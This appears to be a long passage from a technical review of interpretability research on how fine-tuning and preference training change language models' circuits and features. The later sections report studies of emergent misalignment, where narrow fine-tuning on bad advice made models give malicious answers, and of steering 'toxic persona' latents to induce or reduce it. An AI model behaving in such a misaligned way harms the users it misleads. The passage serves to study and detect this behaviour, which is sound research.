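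The rest of the effect came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half of the neurons wrote less along the toxicity direction, and the others wrote more. Setting only the first group to its post-DPO levels lowered Llama's toxicity from 0.496 to 0.278, close to the 0.241 that DPO achieved. Some of that closeness is expected, because Yang and colleagues had selected these neurons for lowering toxicity. Both accounts describe reweighting, but they differ on whether it occurs in a few neurons or nearly all of them.

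Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO spreads small changes across the model because its loss keeps the model close to its starting point. Jain and colleagues trained without this constraint and found compact wrappers. This comparison is only indirect evidence, because the two experiments also differ in their models, tasks and data. In the GRPO runs of Mukherjee and colleagues, removing the KL penalty hardly changed the share of updated weights, which is weak evidence against the idea.

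### Components that change roles

A circuit can keep the same components but change what it does. Chhabra and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2-small on corrupted sentences, in which Mark gives flowers to Mark. After five epochs, the correct name's score had gone from 3.55 above the repeated name's to 11.06 below it. The name movers now copied the repeated name, the heads that had lowered the correct name's score lowered the repeated name's instead, and the inhibition heads hardly mattered any more. A list of the heads involved would look much the same as before, but a readout that took a name mover's output to represent the recipient would now usually get the wrong person. Fine-tuning on correct sentences restored the original roles.

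*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by defining mechanisms through behavior. Two models share a mechanism if their predictions are unaffected by the same changes to the input. In one experiment, the researchers added a small box to each training image, whose position indicated what the image showed. Models trained on these images relied on the box, while models trained without boxes ignored it.

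A test on the weights can establish that two such models differ. It measures the loss along the straight line between their weights, (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂ with t going from 0 to 1. According to Lubana and colleagues, if both models do well but the loss rises to a barrier between them, they must use different mechanisms. The test first has to match up equivalent neurons, since swapping two neurons along with their weights leaves a model's computation unchanged but can create a barrier. The absence of a barrier doesn't prove that the mechanisms are the same.

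Ordinary fine-tuning often produces a model with no barrier between it and the original. Lubana and colleagues found that fine-tuning a box-reliant model on clean images can leave it still relying on the box. A training method designed to move the model across a barrier reduced this reliance more effectively. The models were image classifiers, so the numbers don't apply to language models. But the experiments suggest that a mechanism is more likely to change when the training objective targets it than when the model simply learns a related task.

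Refusal is the clearest case in recent language models where the outcome depends on the training method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) taught three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B) to refuse harmful requests using three methods: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning before each decision, and ORPO. They patched activations between 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to find the components that raised or lowered refusal.

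In Llama, the strongest component after supervised fine-tuning was a single head in layer 30, which lowered refusal (normalised effect −0.33). After training with reasoning, it was the MLP in layer 31, which raised refusal (0.90). After ORPO, the effect was spread over many MLPs. In Gemma, supervised fine-tuning and ORPO gave all the tested components similar positive effects, between 0.24 and 0.47. Training with reasoning produced an uneven circuit, in which one late MLP lowered refusal by 0.44 and another raised it by 0.25. In Qwen, MLPs dominated under every method, but the layer 31 MLP lowered refusal after training with reasoning.

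These large differences don't establish that each method built a new mechanism. The head in Llama's layer 30 lowered refusal under all three methods, by 0.33, 0.20 and 0.15, which looks like one inherited component with three different weights. The component analysis also covered only the fine-tuned models, so it can't separate inherited parts from new ones. On a set of harmful requests that included several kinds of disguise, the three Llama models complied with 34%, 7% and 1%, so some of the differences between methods may reflect how well each model learned to refuse. ORPO also used different training data, because it requires pairs of responses. The measurements are noisy as well. In two runs of the same Gemma model, 18 of the 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance.

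Sinha and colleagues applied six preference-training methods to three chat models. The original and trained models shared most features under every method, but the methods also differed in their effects. KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad, and GRPO made it easier to separate preferred from rejected responses with a linear probe, while DPO and ORPO made it harder in two of the three models. The study included no patching, so we can't tell from it which components produced these differences. Its low-rank adapters also changed only the attention matrices, so none of the six methods could have altered MLP weights, even though MLPs accounted for most of the change in Yang and colleagues' DPO models.

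### Tasks the base model does badly

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) objects that earlier studies chose tasks the base model could already do. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-2 names the right recipient about 98% of the time, and Llama-7B finds the right object two times out of three, compared with one in seven by chance. Strengthening a mechanism that already works is the easiest way to lower the loss.

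A small example shows why. Let the score for the right answer be s = a + uv, where a is the contribution of an existing head and uv is that of a new component, which needs two weights to grow together. At the start a = 1 and u = v = 0.01, and training has to raise s to 2. Gradient descent at first changes a 100 times as fast as u or v, because the gradient for a is proportional to 1, while the gradient for u is proportional to v and the gradient for v to u. With very small steps, a ends at 1.999 and the new component contributes less than 0.001. Adam gives the new component a larger share of the increase, because it moves weights at similar speeds whatever the size of their gradients. If all three weights move by equal amounts, a ends at 1.61 and uv at 0.39, a mixture of strengthening and addition like the one in Goat-7B. If the existing head is useless for the task, so that s = uv, the whole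 increase has to come from the new component under either optimiser.

Wang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models on arithmetic, number sequences and least common multiples, where the base models did poorly. They scored each connection between components with a gradient-based approximation to patching and kept the highest-scoring 5% as the circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, an open base model, the connections changed two to three times as much as the components. Most new components appeared in the middle and later layers, and the early layers hardly changed.

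This is evidence for rewiring, but weaker than the ratio suggests. A component stays in the circuit as long as any one of its connections does, so components would tend to change less than connections even if training rewired connections at random. The base model also gets most of the answers wrong with its original circuit, so although fine-tuning reused that circuit's components, this doesn't show that the base model already had a method for arithmetic that only needed strengthening.

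Training in long-form reasoning is closer to current practice. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) compared circuits in Qwen models before and after distillation, supervised fine-tuning and GRPO. After distillation, the circuit kept about two-thirds of its original heads and all of its MLPs, and it gained many new heads. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning text also added many heads. About half of these appeared within 100 steps, and most remained until the end. Under GRPO, fewer heads appeared, and they came and went as the reward fluctuated. In one run, the circuit at step 2,500 contained a single new head. This is consistent with the finding that reinforcement learning also changes weights and activations less.

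It is less certain whether the new heads do the reasoning. Switching off a handful of them in a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-question mathematics competition, from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one question. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the same intervention raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. Removing about ten new heads after supervised fine-tuning often brought scores close to zero. Removing heads involved in trivia questions from the smaller distilled model had the same effect, so such a collapse isn't specific to reasoning.

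Park and colleagues traced the base model's circuits on the openings of its own answers, and the trained model's circuits on openings such as "Okay, so I have this problem". This adds to the doubt, since some heads may count as new only because the two models were given different text. Running both models on both kinds of opening would show whether the new heads come from the training or the text.

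The experiments on harder tasks thus don't rule out new mechanisms, but they don't clearly demonstrate one either. The language models in these studies are also small by current standards. None has more than 9 billion parameters, and the GRPO circuits come from models of about 1 to 1.5 billion. If reinforcement learning ran long enough to teach a large model things its base version could hardly ever do, the gradient would have less to strengthen in existing components, and the toy calculation suggests that new components would then contribute more.

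## Whether base-model features still describe the chat model

Circuit studies examine one task at a time, while a sparse autoencoder's dictionary covers tens of thousands of features and so allows a broader comparison of the base and chat models. If post-training mostly reuses the base model's features, a dictionary learned from the base model should also describe the chat model's activations.

### The transfer test

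To test whether base-model features still describe the chat model, researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the base model's activations at one layer. They then run the chat model on some text and use the same autoencoder to reconstruct the chat model's activations at that layer. They compare the result with the reconstruction from an autoencoder trained on the chat model itself, which shows how good a reconstruction they could hope for.

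One way to grade the result is by its unexplained variance,

Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²,

where x̂ is the reconstruction of the activation x, and x̄ is the average activation. The value is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one that always returns the average. Take the four toy prompts again, with activations (4, 1, 2), (2, 1, 2), (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0). Suppose a dictionary gets the first and third coordinates right but always returns the average, 0.5, for the second. The squared errors add up to 3 and the squared distances from the average to 13, so 23% of the variance is unexplained. The harmfulness readout would still classify all four reconstructions correctly.

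The other common measure, loss recovered, depends on what the later layers do with the reconstruction. Researchers insert x̂ in place of x, let the rest of the model run, and measure the average loss −log p on the next token. They compare it with the loss of the intact model and with the loss after setting the activation to zero, which deletes everything the model has computed so far:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_rebuilt) / (L_zero − L_intact).

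In 2024, interpretability researchers ran this test on middle-layer activations from three pairs of small models. When the chat version of Mistral-7B read ordinary text, its loss was 1.70 with these activations intact, 10.37 with them deleted, and 1.80 with them rebuilt from the base model's dictionary. The base model's dictionary therefore recovered (10.37 − 1.80)/(10.37 − 1.70) = 98.85% of the loss, and the chat model's own dictionary recovered only slightly more, 99.01%. But the base model's dictionary explained only 60.9% of the variance, compared with 69.2% for the chat model's own, and used more latents per token (126 on average instead of 101).

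The two measures disagree because they weigh errors differently. Unexplained variance counts errors in every direction equally, even directions that no later layer uses, while the loss reflects only errors that change the model's next-token predictions on the test text. Post-training may have moved activations along directions that have little effect on predicting web pages but a large effect on how an assistant answers.

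Deleting a whole layer is also a lenient baseline. Mistral-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so guessing among them at random would give a loss of log 32,000 = 10.37. The deletion therefore reduces the model to random guessing, and any reconstruction that preserves basic grammar and vocabulary will recover most of the difference. The researchers also tested both dictionaries on the chat model's own answers to about 50 instructions. The base model's dictionary recovered 97.4% of the loss and the chat model's recovered 97.7%. Yet the loss roughly tripled, from 0.16 to 0.49 with the base model's dictionary and 0.46 with the chat model's. With either dictionary, the model's typical probability for the next token fell from 85% to a little over 60%.

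| Chat model | Own dictionary: loss recovered | Own dictionary: variance explained | Base dictionary: loss recovered | Base dictionary: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 99.0% | 69.2% | 98.9% | 60.9% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 95.8% | 76.1% | 97.6% | 59.2% |
| Gemma v1 2B | 99.4% | 79.1% | 25.3% | −1,499% |

The Qwen result shows that a low loss can be a misleading sign of how well base-model features describe the chat model. The base model's dictionary recovered more of the chat model's loss than the chat model's own dictionary did, but explained much less of the variance. One possible reason is that Qwen's base model predicts this kind of text better than its chat model does, with a loss of 2.29 against 2.99. Rebuilding the activations from base-model features may therefore lower the loss by undoing part of the post-training.

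### Where the base model's dictionary fails

The table excludes about 0.2% of tokens, whose activation vectors are extremely long. Most of these tokens are line breaks or the marker that opens a document. When they are included, the variance that the base model's dictionary explains in Mistral's chat model drops from 60.9% to 32.2%, although the loss recovered is still 98.4%. A little further training of that dictionary, on 5 million chat-model activations, raised the explained variance to 65.4% with the long vectors included. A dictionary trained from scratch on 800 million tokens reached 69.4%.

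The base model's dictionary failed more seriously on Gemma v1 2B, where its squared error was 16 times the variance of the activations. Always returning the average activation would have been far better. This is probably because the weights of Gemma's base and chat models differed unusually much. Another test that year compared a Gemma 2B model fine-tuned on Python code with a Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics. The average cosine between activations before and after training was 0.67 for Gemma and 0.96 for Mistral. For a sample of latents, the correlation between their activity before and after training averaged 0.39 in Gemma and 0.96 in Mistral. The similarity of the activations was thus a fair indicator of whether the dictionary would transfer, though two models are too few to establish a rule.

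The problem did not recur in the next Gemma generation. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) inserted reconstructions from a Gemma 2 2B base dictionary into both the base and chat models. The loss rose by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model. The dictionary therefore works about as well on the chat model as on the base model, but not very well on either, since an increase of that size more than halves the typical probability of the right token.

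In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and applied them to the chat version on about 4,000 conversations. They found no significant degradation except at the last layer. At layer 15, replacing the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the chat model. They warn that this doesn't necessarily mean the dictionary fits the chat model better, because predictions on conversations may be less sensitive to errors. They also had no dictionary trained on the chat model for comparison, so their result can't show how much one would help.

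*DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared base and chat dictionaries on the chat version of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right. At five layers between 1 and 23, the two dictionaries worked almost equally well. At layer 27, the deepest tested, the base dictionary raised the loss considerably more than the chat dictionary, especially when the model was answering instructions. The gap at layer 27 is probably not specific to diffusion models, because activations also change most near the output in ordinary language models.

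Explained-variance figures from different papers are hard to compare because papers calculate them differently. *Llama Scope* and *DLM-Scope* divide the squared error by the squared length of the activation, without first subtracting the average activation. Suppose the average activation has length 10, individual activations typically lie 2 away from it, and the squared error is 2. The formula above, which subtracts the average, gives 2/4, or 50% unexplained, while theirs gives 2/104, or about 2%.

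### The same dictionary, but different latents

Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't show that each feature fires as it did before. The toy dictionary rebuilt one harmful prompt's activation as 3 times (2/3, 1/3, 2/3) plus 2 times (1, 0, 0). If post-training changes those coefficients to 1 and 4, the dictionary still rebuilds the new activation exactly. But the harmfulness latent, which is the first direction, falls from 3 to 1, so a cutoff of 2 on that latent would now miss the prompt.

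Galichin and colleagues looked for changes of this kind in six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, at three depths in each. Giving the base model conversations instead of web text raised its dictionary's unexplained variance by about 5 percentage points. Switching to the chat model, still on conversations, added another 2 to 3 points. Most of the decline in fit therefore came from using the dictionary on a kind of text it wasn't trained on, rather than from post-training.

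In total, the base dictionaries left about 9 points more unexplained than dictionaries trained on the chat models. The chat dictionaries were trained on only a quarter as many tokens, so the gap might have been wider with equal training data. The Qwen models showed almost no decline in any setting. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's pretraining data, which already included many conversations. If they are right, how much a chat model differs from its base model depends partly on what the developer counts as pretraining.

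The obvious explanation for successful transfer is that post-training hardly moves the activations. To test it, the researchers ran both models on the same 10 million tokens of web text and kept the tokens where the two activations had a cosine below 0.9. In the median model, these made up 13.0% of tokens at the early layer, 17.1% at the middle layer and 12.7% at the late layer. For these tokens they calculated two ratios. The explained ratio is

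ER = ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖²,

averaged over tokens above and below the line. A value below 1 means that the dictionary's reconstruction is closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's activation is. The intersection ratio compares F_base and F_chat, the sets of latents that fire in the two models on the same token:

IR = |F_base ∩ F_chat| / |F_base ∪ F_chat|.

The explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, and the intersection ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. If each model has 100 active latents, the two models share about 18 of them at an intersection ratio of 0.1 and about 67 at 0.5. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the chat model uses the same set of features as the base model but activates different ones.

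The explained ratio is weaker evidence than it looks because of how the researchers selected the tokens. If two activations have equal length and a cosine below 0.9, the squared distance between them is more than 2(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 times their squared length. A dictionary that leaves an error of 0.1 times the squared length will have an explained ratio below 0.5, regardless of what post-training did. The ratio does show that the dictionary captures something specific to the chat model, beyond what the two models share.

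The intersection ratio needs a baseline. The encoder keeps the 100 strongest latents, so a tiny change in the activation can replace the one ranked 100th with the one ranked 101st. A latent can also fire in place of a similar one. Some of the turnover probably reflects a real change in which features fire. The ratio for tokens where the two activations are nearly identical would show how much is noise, but the paper doesn't report it.

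### How much of refusal comes from old features

Refusal is a good test of feature drift because chat models refuse harmful requests and base models generally don't. Earlier work had found that a single direction largely controls refusal in chat models. This direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, measured just before the answer begins. In Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues tried to rebuild it from the base model's dictionary. They chose the latents whose activity rose most on harmful requests, then looked for the combination of their directions, using no negative weights, that was closest to the refusal direction.

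The best combination of 64 latents chosen from the chat model's activity had a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction, compared with 0.34 for 64 latents chosen from the base model's activity. The two sets had only five latents in common, so different latents respond to harmful requests in the two models. Both cosines are well above the 0.17 expected from 64 random directions, which would capture only about 3% of the refusal direction's squared length in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activations.

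Still, about three-quarters of the refusal direction, measured by squared length, lies outside the 64 latents, because their best-fitting combination captures only the cosine squared (0.51² ≈ 0.26). Some of that remainder may lie along old latents that the selection missed. Some may correspond to base-model features that a dictionary trained on web text didn't learn. Galichin and colleagues support this second possibility by citing an earlier experiment in which dictionaries trained on the base model's activations for chat text could approximate refusal directions. Post-training may also have added something new. The researchers had dictionaries trained on the chat models, and fitting the refusal direction with those would have helped to separate these cases. If the chat model's own latents did no better than 0.51, the method would be a more likely explanation for the missing part than the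 training.

The part of the direction that the old latents capture still helps to produce refusal after post-training. When the researchers added the rebuilt direction to the chat model's activations, the model refused about half of a set of harmless requests. With the direction rebuilt from the base model's choice of latents, it refused fewer than 5%.

The chat model received each request inside its usual conversation markers, while the base model received the bare request followed by a line break, so some latents may differ between the two sets because of the format. Given this and the missing three-quarters, the experiment shows that feature drift contributes to refusal, but it does not establish the paper's broader claim that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts instead of learning new ones. A base model's dictionary could not establish that claim by itself, because it contains no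 latents for features found only in the chat model.

### Persona features and emergent misalignment

A language model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, sometimes starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) traced it to features that GPT-4o already had before any post-training.

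"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" trained a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model and applied it to the post-trained model, before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. It kept 1,000 of the latents that had become more active on average across 44 test prompts. It then steered the model with each one by adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations while the model wrote. Ten latents stood out for making the original GPT-4o misaligned when added and reducing misalignment in the fine-tuned models when subtracted.

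The strongest latent, which the researchers named "toxic persona", fires on quotations from morally questionable characters in web text and on prompts that ask the model to play a character without limits in chat logs. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of characters, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice. Those characters also behave badly in other ways, which would explain why the model does too.

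The latent also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared only when bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Across the models fine-tuned on synthetic data, the increase in the latent's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

This is strong evidence that an old direction remained usable, but the training was brief. Wang and colleagues caution that longer and broader post-training might change the representations enough to require other tools, such as crosscoders. They also found that some models fine-tuned on human-written data gave mildly misaligned and slightly incoherent answers even though the toxic persona latent hardly activated.

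In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in four open chat models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, to exclude changes caused by the subject matter. Latents for unrestricted personas, sarcasm and manipulation again became more active, while those for refusal and the assistant's identity became less active. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single latent made 62% of the answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

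The size of a latent's shift is a poor measure of its importance. Most of the latents that shifted furthest had no apparent connection to misalignment and responded to things like the structure of a conversation. Vetter and colleagues selected about 30 candidates per model by their meaning, and 20% of these could cause misalignment. How far a latent had shifted didn't predict how well it did so, and latents picked at random from those with the largest shifts almost never had an effect. Some latents that caused misalignment in an aligned model also failed to reduce it in a misaligned one, so even when steering with a latent produces a behavior, the fine-tuned model may not produce it that way.

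Only 7% to 27% of the latents showed any change in activity on the 44 test prompts, but fine-tuning may have changed others too. Most latents in a dictionary of 131,000 or more probably never fire on so little text. A latent that fires in neither model shows no change, even if its activity would differ between the two models on other prompts.

*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a few features matter most. It fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on mathematical reasoning and found that the largest shifts at layer 25 were concentrated in a small subset of latents. It then set the most-shifted latents to zero, a few more at a time, and measured accuracy on a mathematics test. The results linked this subset to the skill the training was meant to improve.

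Features can also help predict how training will change a model. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) extracts directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, using only a definition of each trait. Adding a direction to the activations makes the model express the trait. The paper also uses these directions to predict and control personality changes during training. Because the traits are those of an assistant, the result is mainly evidence about how further fine-tuning affects a chat model's features, and weaker evidence about the larger step from base model to chat model.

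### Backtracking in reasoning models

Reasoning models often write "Wait" and reconsider what they just wrote, which base models rarely do. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, asked whether this behavior uses representations the base model already has. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 reasoning model.

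The researchers had the distilled model write out its reasoning on 300 problems and ran both models on the resulting text. At layer 10, they averaged each model's activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each point where the distilled model backtracked, or changed course, and subtracted the average over the whole text. The two resulting directions, one per model, had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model's activations made the distilled model backtrack much more often, about as much as adding its own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack.

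The direction existed before the training, but only the distilled model responds to it by backtracking. Its later layers seem to have learned a new response to the direction, whereas in the persona case fine-tuning made an old feature fire more often. The effect isn't just to make the word "Wait" more likely, because the base model's direction doesn't point towards the output for that word. Adding the direction also raised the rate of backtracking much more than adding random noise did, although noise raised it somewhat.

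It is less clear what the direction represents. It is present to some degree in most activations, and a readout built on it predicts backtracking poorly. The model sometimes backtracks when the direction is absent and sometimes continues as before when it is present. Ward and colleagues suspect that the direction represents something more abstract that the two models use differently, and that it is one of several cues for backtracking. They studied only one pair of models, and they present the result as proof that such directions exist, not as an account of how reasoning works in general.

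### Whether the direction still means the same thing

If a latent starts to fire on new inputs, either the model's situation has changed or the latent's meaning has. After fine-tuning on bad advice, the toxic persona latent fires more when a user asks an ordinary question. If the latent means "the speaker is a morally questionable character", it has kept its meaning, because the model is now writing as that character. If someone had labelled it "the user's message is toxic", the same activity would look like an error, because the question isn't toxic. Both labels fit the web text, where the model only reads what others have written, but they lead to different conclusions once the model is one of the speakers.

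The refusal latents have the same ambiguity, and in their case it could be dangerous. If some of them fire in web text when a person apologises or turns down a request, then in the chat model they would indicate that a refusal is coming. In tests, they would seem to detect harmfulness, because the model refuses nearly all harmful requests, but they would not fire when the model was about to comply with one. Galichin and colleagues don't describe what their 64 latents respond to in web text, so this possibility remains open.

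The ambiguity remains even when the dictionary is kept fixed. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, which tracks latents in Gemma 3 1B during training on four tasks, argues that any change in a fixed dictionary's latents reflects a genuine change in the model's representations. The activations must have changed, but they may only be encoding the same information differently. Suppose the toy harmfulness direction turns from (2, 1, 2) to (2, 2, 1), and the dictionary also has an unrelated latent along (0, 1, −1), scaled to length 1. An activation of (2, 1, 2) scores −0.71 on that latent and an activation of (2, 2, 1) scores +0.71, so the latent starts firing on harmful prompts. This looks like an old feature taking on a new role, although the model represents the same information as before.

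Independent labels can separate these cases. For the refusal latents, researchers could collect harmful requests that the chat model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, then check which set activates the latents. Steering would provide a second check. If a latent represents harmfulness, steering it should affect more than refusal, and might, for instance, also change the model's answer when someone asks whether a request is harmful.

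A direction can lose accuracy even without any training. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* prompted a model to play different characters and extracted directions for traits such as assertiveness under each one. The direction for a trait varied with the character, and probes and steering worked less well where the directions differed more. Post-training gives a model a new default character, the assistant. This change alone may make a readout fitted on the base model less accurate, even if the base model's dictionary still reconstructs the chat model's activations well.

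## Which features appear only after chat training

Researchers look for features that only the chat model has by using a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary from both models. A dictionary learned from the base model alone can't reveal these features.

### Two reconstructions from one set of latents

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the crosscoder at Anthropic, in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They run the same text through both models and take the two activations at one layer, h_base and h_chat, for each token. An encoder turns this pair into a single set of latent activations f₁, f₂ and so on, most of which are zero. The crosscoder then rebuilds both activations from that one set:

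ĥ_base = Σ fⱼ dⱼ,base + c_base

ĥ_chat = Σ fⱼ dⱼ,chat + c_chat

Here dⱼ,base and dⱼ,chat are the two directions of latent j, and the c's are learned offsets. Training minimises

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σ fⱼ (‖dⱼ,base‖ + ‖dⱼ,chat‖).

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third, the L1 penalty, adds up each active latent's activation times the total length of its directions, which keeps the number of active latents small.

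If a latent is useful for only one model, its direction in the other model adds to the penalty without any benefit, so training shrinks that direction towards zero. This works because the penalty adds the lengths of the two directions. Suppose a latent's chat direction has length 3 and its base direction has length 0.3. Removing the base direction lowers the penalty by 0.3. If the penalty instead used the length of both directions combined into one vector, √(3² + 0.3²) ≈ 3.015, removing the base direction would lower it by only 0.015.

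Researchers then sort the latents by their relative norm:

½ · (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)).

The three latents below show how the score works in a three-dimensional activation space.

| Base direction | Chat direction | Lengths | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 2) | (0.1, 0.2, 0.2) | 3 and 0.3 | ½(1 − 2.7/3) = 0.05 | Base-only |
| (2, 1, 2) | (2, 2, 1) | 3 and 3 | ½(1 + 0/3) = 0.5 | Shared |
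| (0.2, −0.2, 0.1) | (2, −2, 1) | 0.3 and 3 | ½(1 + 2.7/3) = 0.95 | Chat-only |

A latent usually counts as base-only if it scores 0 to 0.1, shared if it scores 0.4 to 0.6, and chat-only if it scores 0.9 to 1. A chat-only latent's base direction is therefore at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. The score ignores angles, so the second latent scores exactly 0.5 even though its direction turned by 27° between the models. Sinha and colleagues also measure the angle, so they can separate redirected latents from unchanged ones.

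Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear clusters, one shared by both models and one exclusive to each. Each exclusive cluster contained between 4,000 and 5,000 latents. Some of the base-only latents represented conversations between a human and an assistant that conflict with how Claude is trained to behave. Almost all the shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models. For a few thousand, the directions were nearly unrelated or opposed, and the researchers suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way.

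Fine-tuning may have added a few thousand features and removed about as many, which was the simplest interpretation of the results. But most of the exclusive latents had no obvious meaning, and the work was presented as preliminary.

### How the penalty creates false chat-only latents

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the L1 penalty can make a concept look chat-only when both models have it.

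The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept lies along the same unit direction in both models, with strength 2 in the chat model and 1 in the base model. With the latent's activation fixed at 1 and the penalty weight λ at 2, the loss is (2 − p)² + (1 − q)² + 2(p + q), where p is the length of the chat direction and q is the length of the base direction. The loss is lowest at p = 1 and q = 0. The penalty shortens both directions by 1, which halves the chat direction and removes the base direction. The latent therefore scores 1 instead of the 0.75 it would score without the penalty. The concept is still in the base model's activations, but the crosscoder leaves it in the reconstruction error.

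The second is latent decoupling. Suppose a concept is active in both models on 90 tokens and in the chat model alone on 10 more, always with strength 1. One way to represent it is with a shared latent for the 90 tokens and a chat-only latent for the 10. If all directions have length 1, the shared latent adds 2 to the penalty per token because it has a direction in each model, so the total is 90 × 2 + 10 × 1 = 190, in units of λ. A chat-only latent active on all 100 tokens and a base-only latent active on the 90 would reconstruct the activations equally well, with the same penalty of 100 + 90 = 190. Since the loss is the same, training may produce the second representation, which has a "chat-only" latent for a concept that is also active in the base model on 90 of the 100 tokens.

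Minder and colleagues detect both errors with a test called latent scaling. For a suspected latent, they find the multiplier β that brings β · f · d_chat as close as possible to the base model's activations, and a second multiplier that does the same for the chat model's activations. The ratio of the first to the second is near 0 if only the chat model has the concept and near 1 if both have it equally. To tell which error occurred, they calculate the ratio separately for what the crosscoder failed to rebuild and for what it rebuilt.

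In the shrinkage example, the base model's leftover activation contains the concept at half the chat model's strength, so the error ratio is 0.5. In the decoupling example, the base reconstruction contains the concept on 90 of the 100 tokens where the latent fires, so the reconstruction ratio is 0.9. Minder and colleagues count a latent as truly chat-specific only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5, so neither example qualifies.

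BatchTopK training avoids most of these errors by replacing the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of activations. In a batch of n tokens, it keeps the n × k strongest latent activations and sets the rest to zero. Training no longer penalizes long directions, so no direction shrinks to zero while it is still useful. The limit also discourages decoupling, which in the example uses 190 activations instead of the 100 in the natural description.

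### How many chat-only latents survive

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents each. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, or 4.3% of its dictionary, but 2,132 of them were false by a lenient standard (a ratio above 0.6). The number that count as genuine depends on the cutoff, since both ratios were below 0.6 for 982 latents, below 0.4 for 201, and below 0.2 for only 13. The BatchTopK crosscoder produced 134 chat-only latents, or 0.2% of its dictionary, and only one was false.

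The same thing happened in four other comparisons. The last two start from models that had already been post-trained, so "exclusive" in those cases means exclusive to the later model.

| Models compared | Exclusive latents, L1 | False | Exclusive latents, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
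| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B, before and after ProRL | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The BatchTopK crosscoder found no exclusive latents for the ProRL run, and none with both ratios below 0.2. This is surprising because the run changed most of the model's weights, though it hardly rotated their main directions.

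The figure of 134 for Gemma isn't definite, because relative norm and latent scaling don't select exactly the same latents. In the BatchTopK dictionary, 301 latents had both ratios below 0.2 and 2,035 had both below 0.6. Depending on the threshold, between 0.4% and 2.8% of the dictionary is specific to the chat model.

The two crosscoders also differ in how closely the base and chat directions of their shared latents match. The cosine between the two directions was above 0.9 for 90% of shared latents in the L1 version and 61% in the BatchTopK version. The models and the layer were the same, so at least some of this difference comes from the method. But if the 61% figure is closer to the truth, redirected old features would far outnumber new ones, since about 24,000 shared latents would have turned by more than 26°, compared with 134 that are chat-only.

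### What the chat-only latents do

Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents have a clear meaning. One fires when a user states something false. Its activation is 48 for the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and zero for the claim that it is in Paris. Others respond to jokes, requests for a summary, or questions about the model's own feelings.

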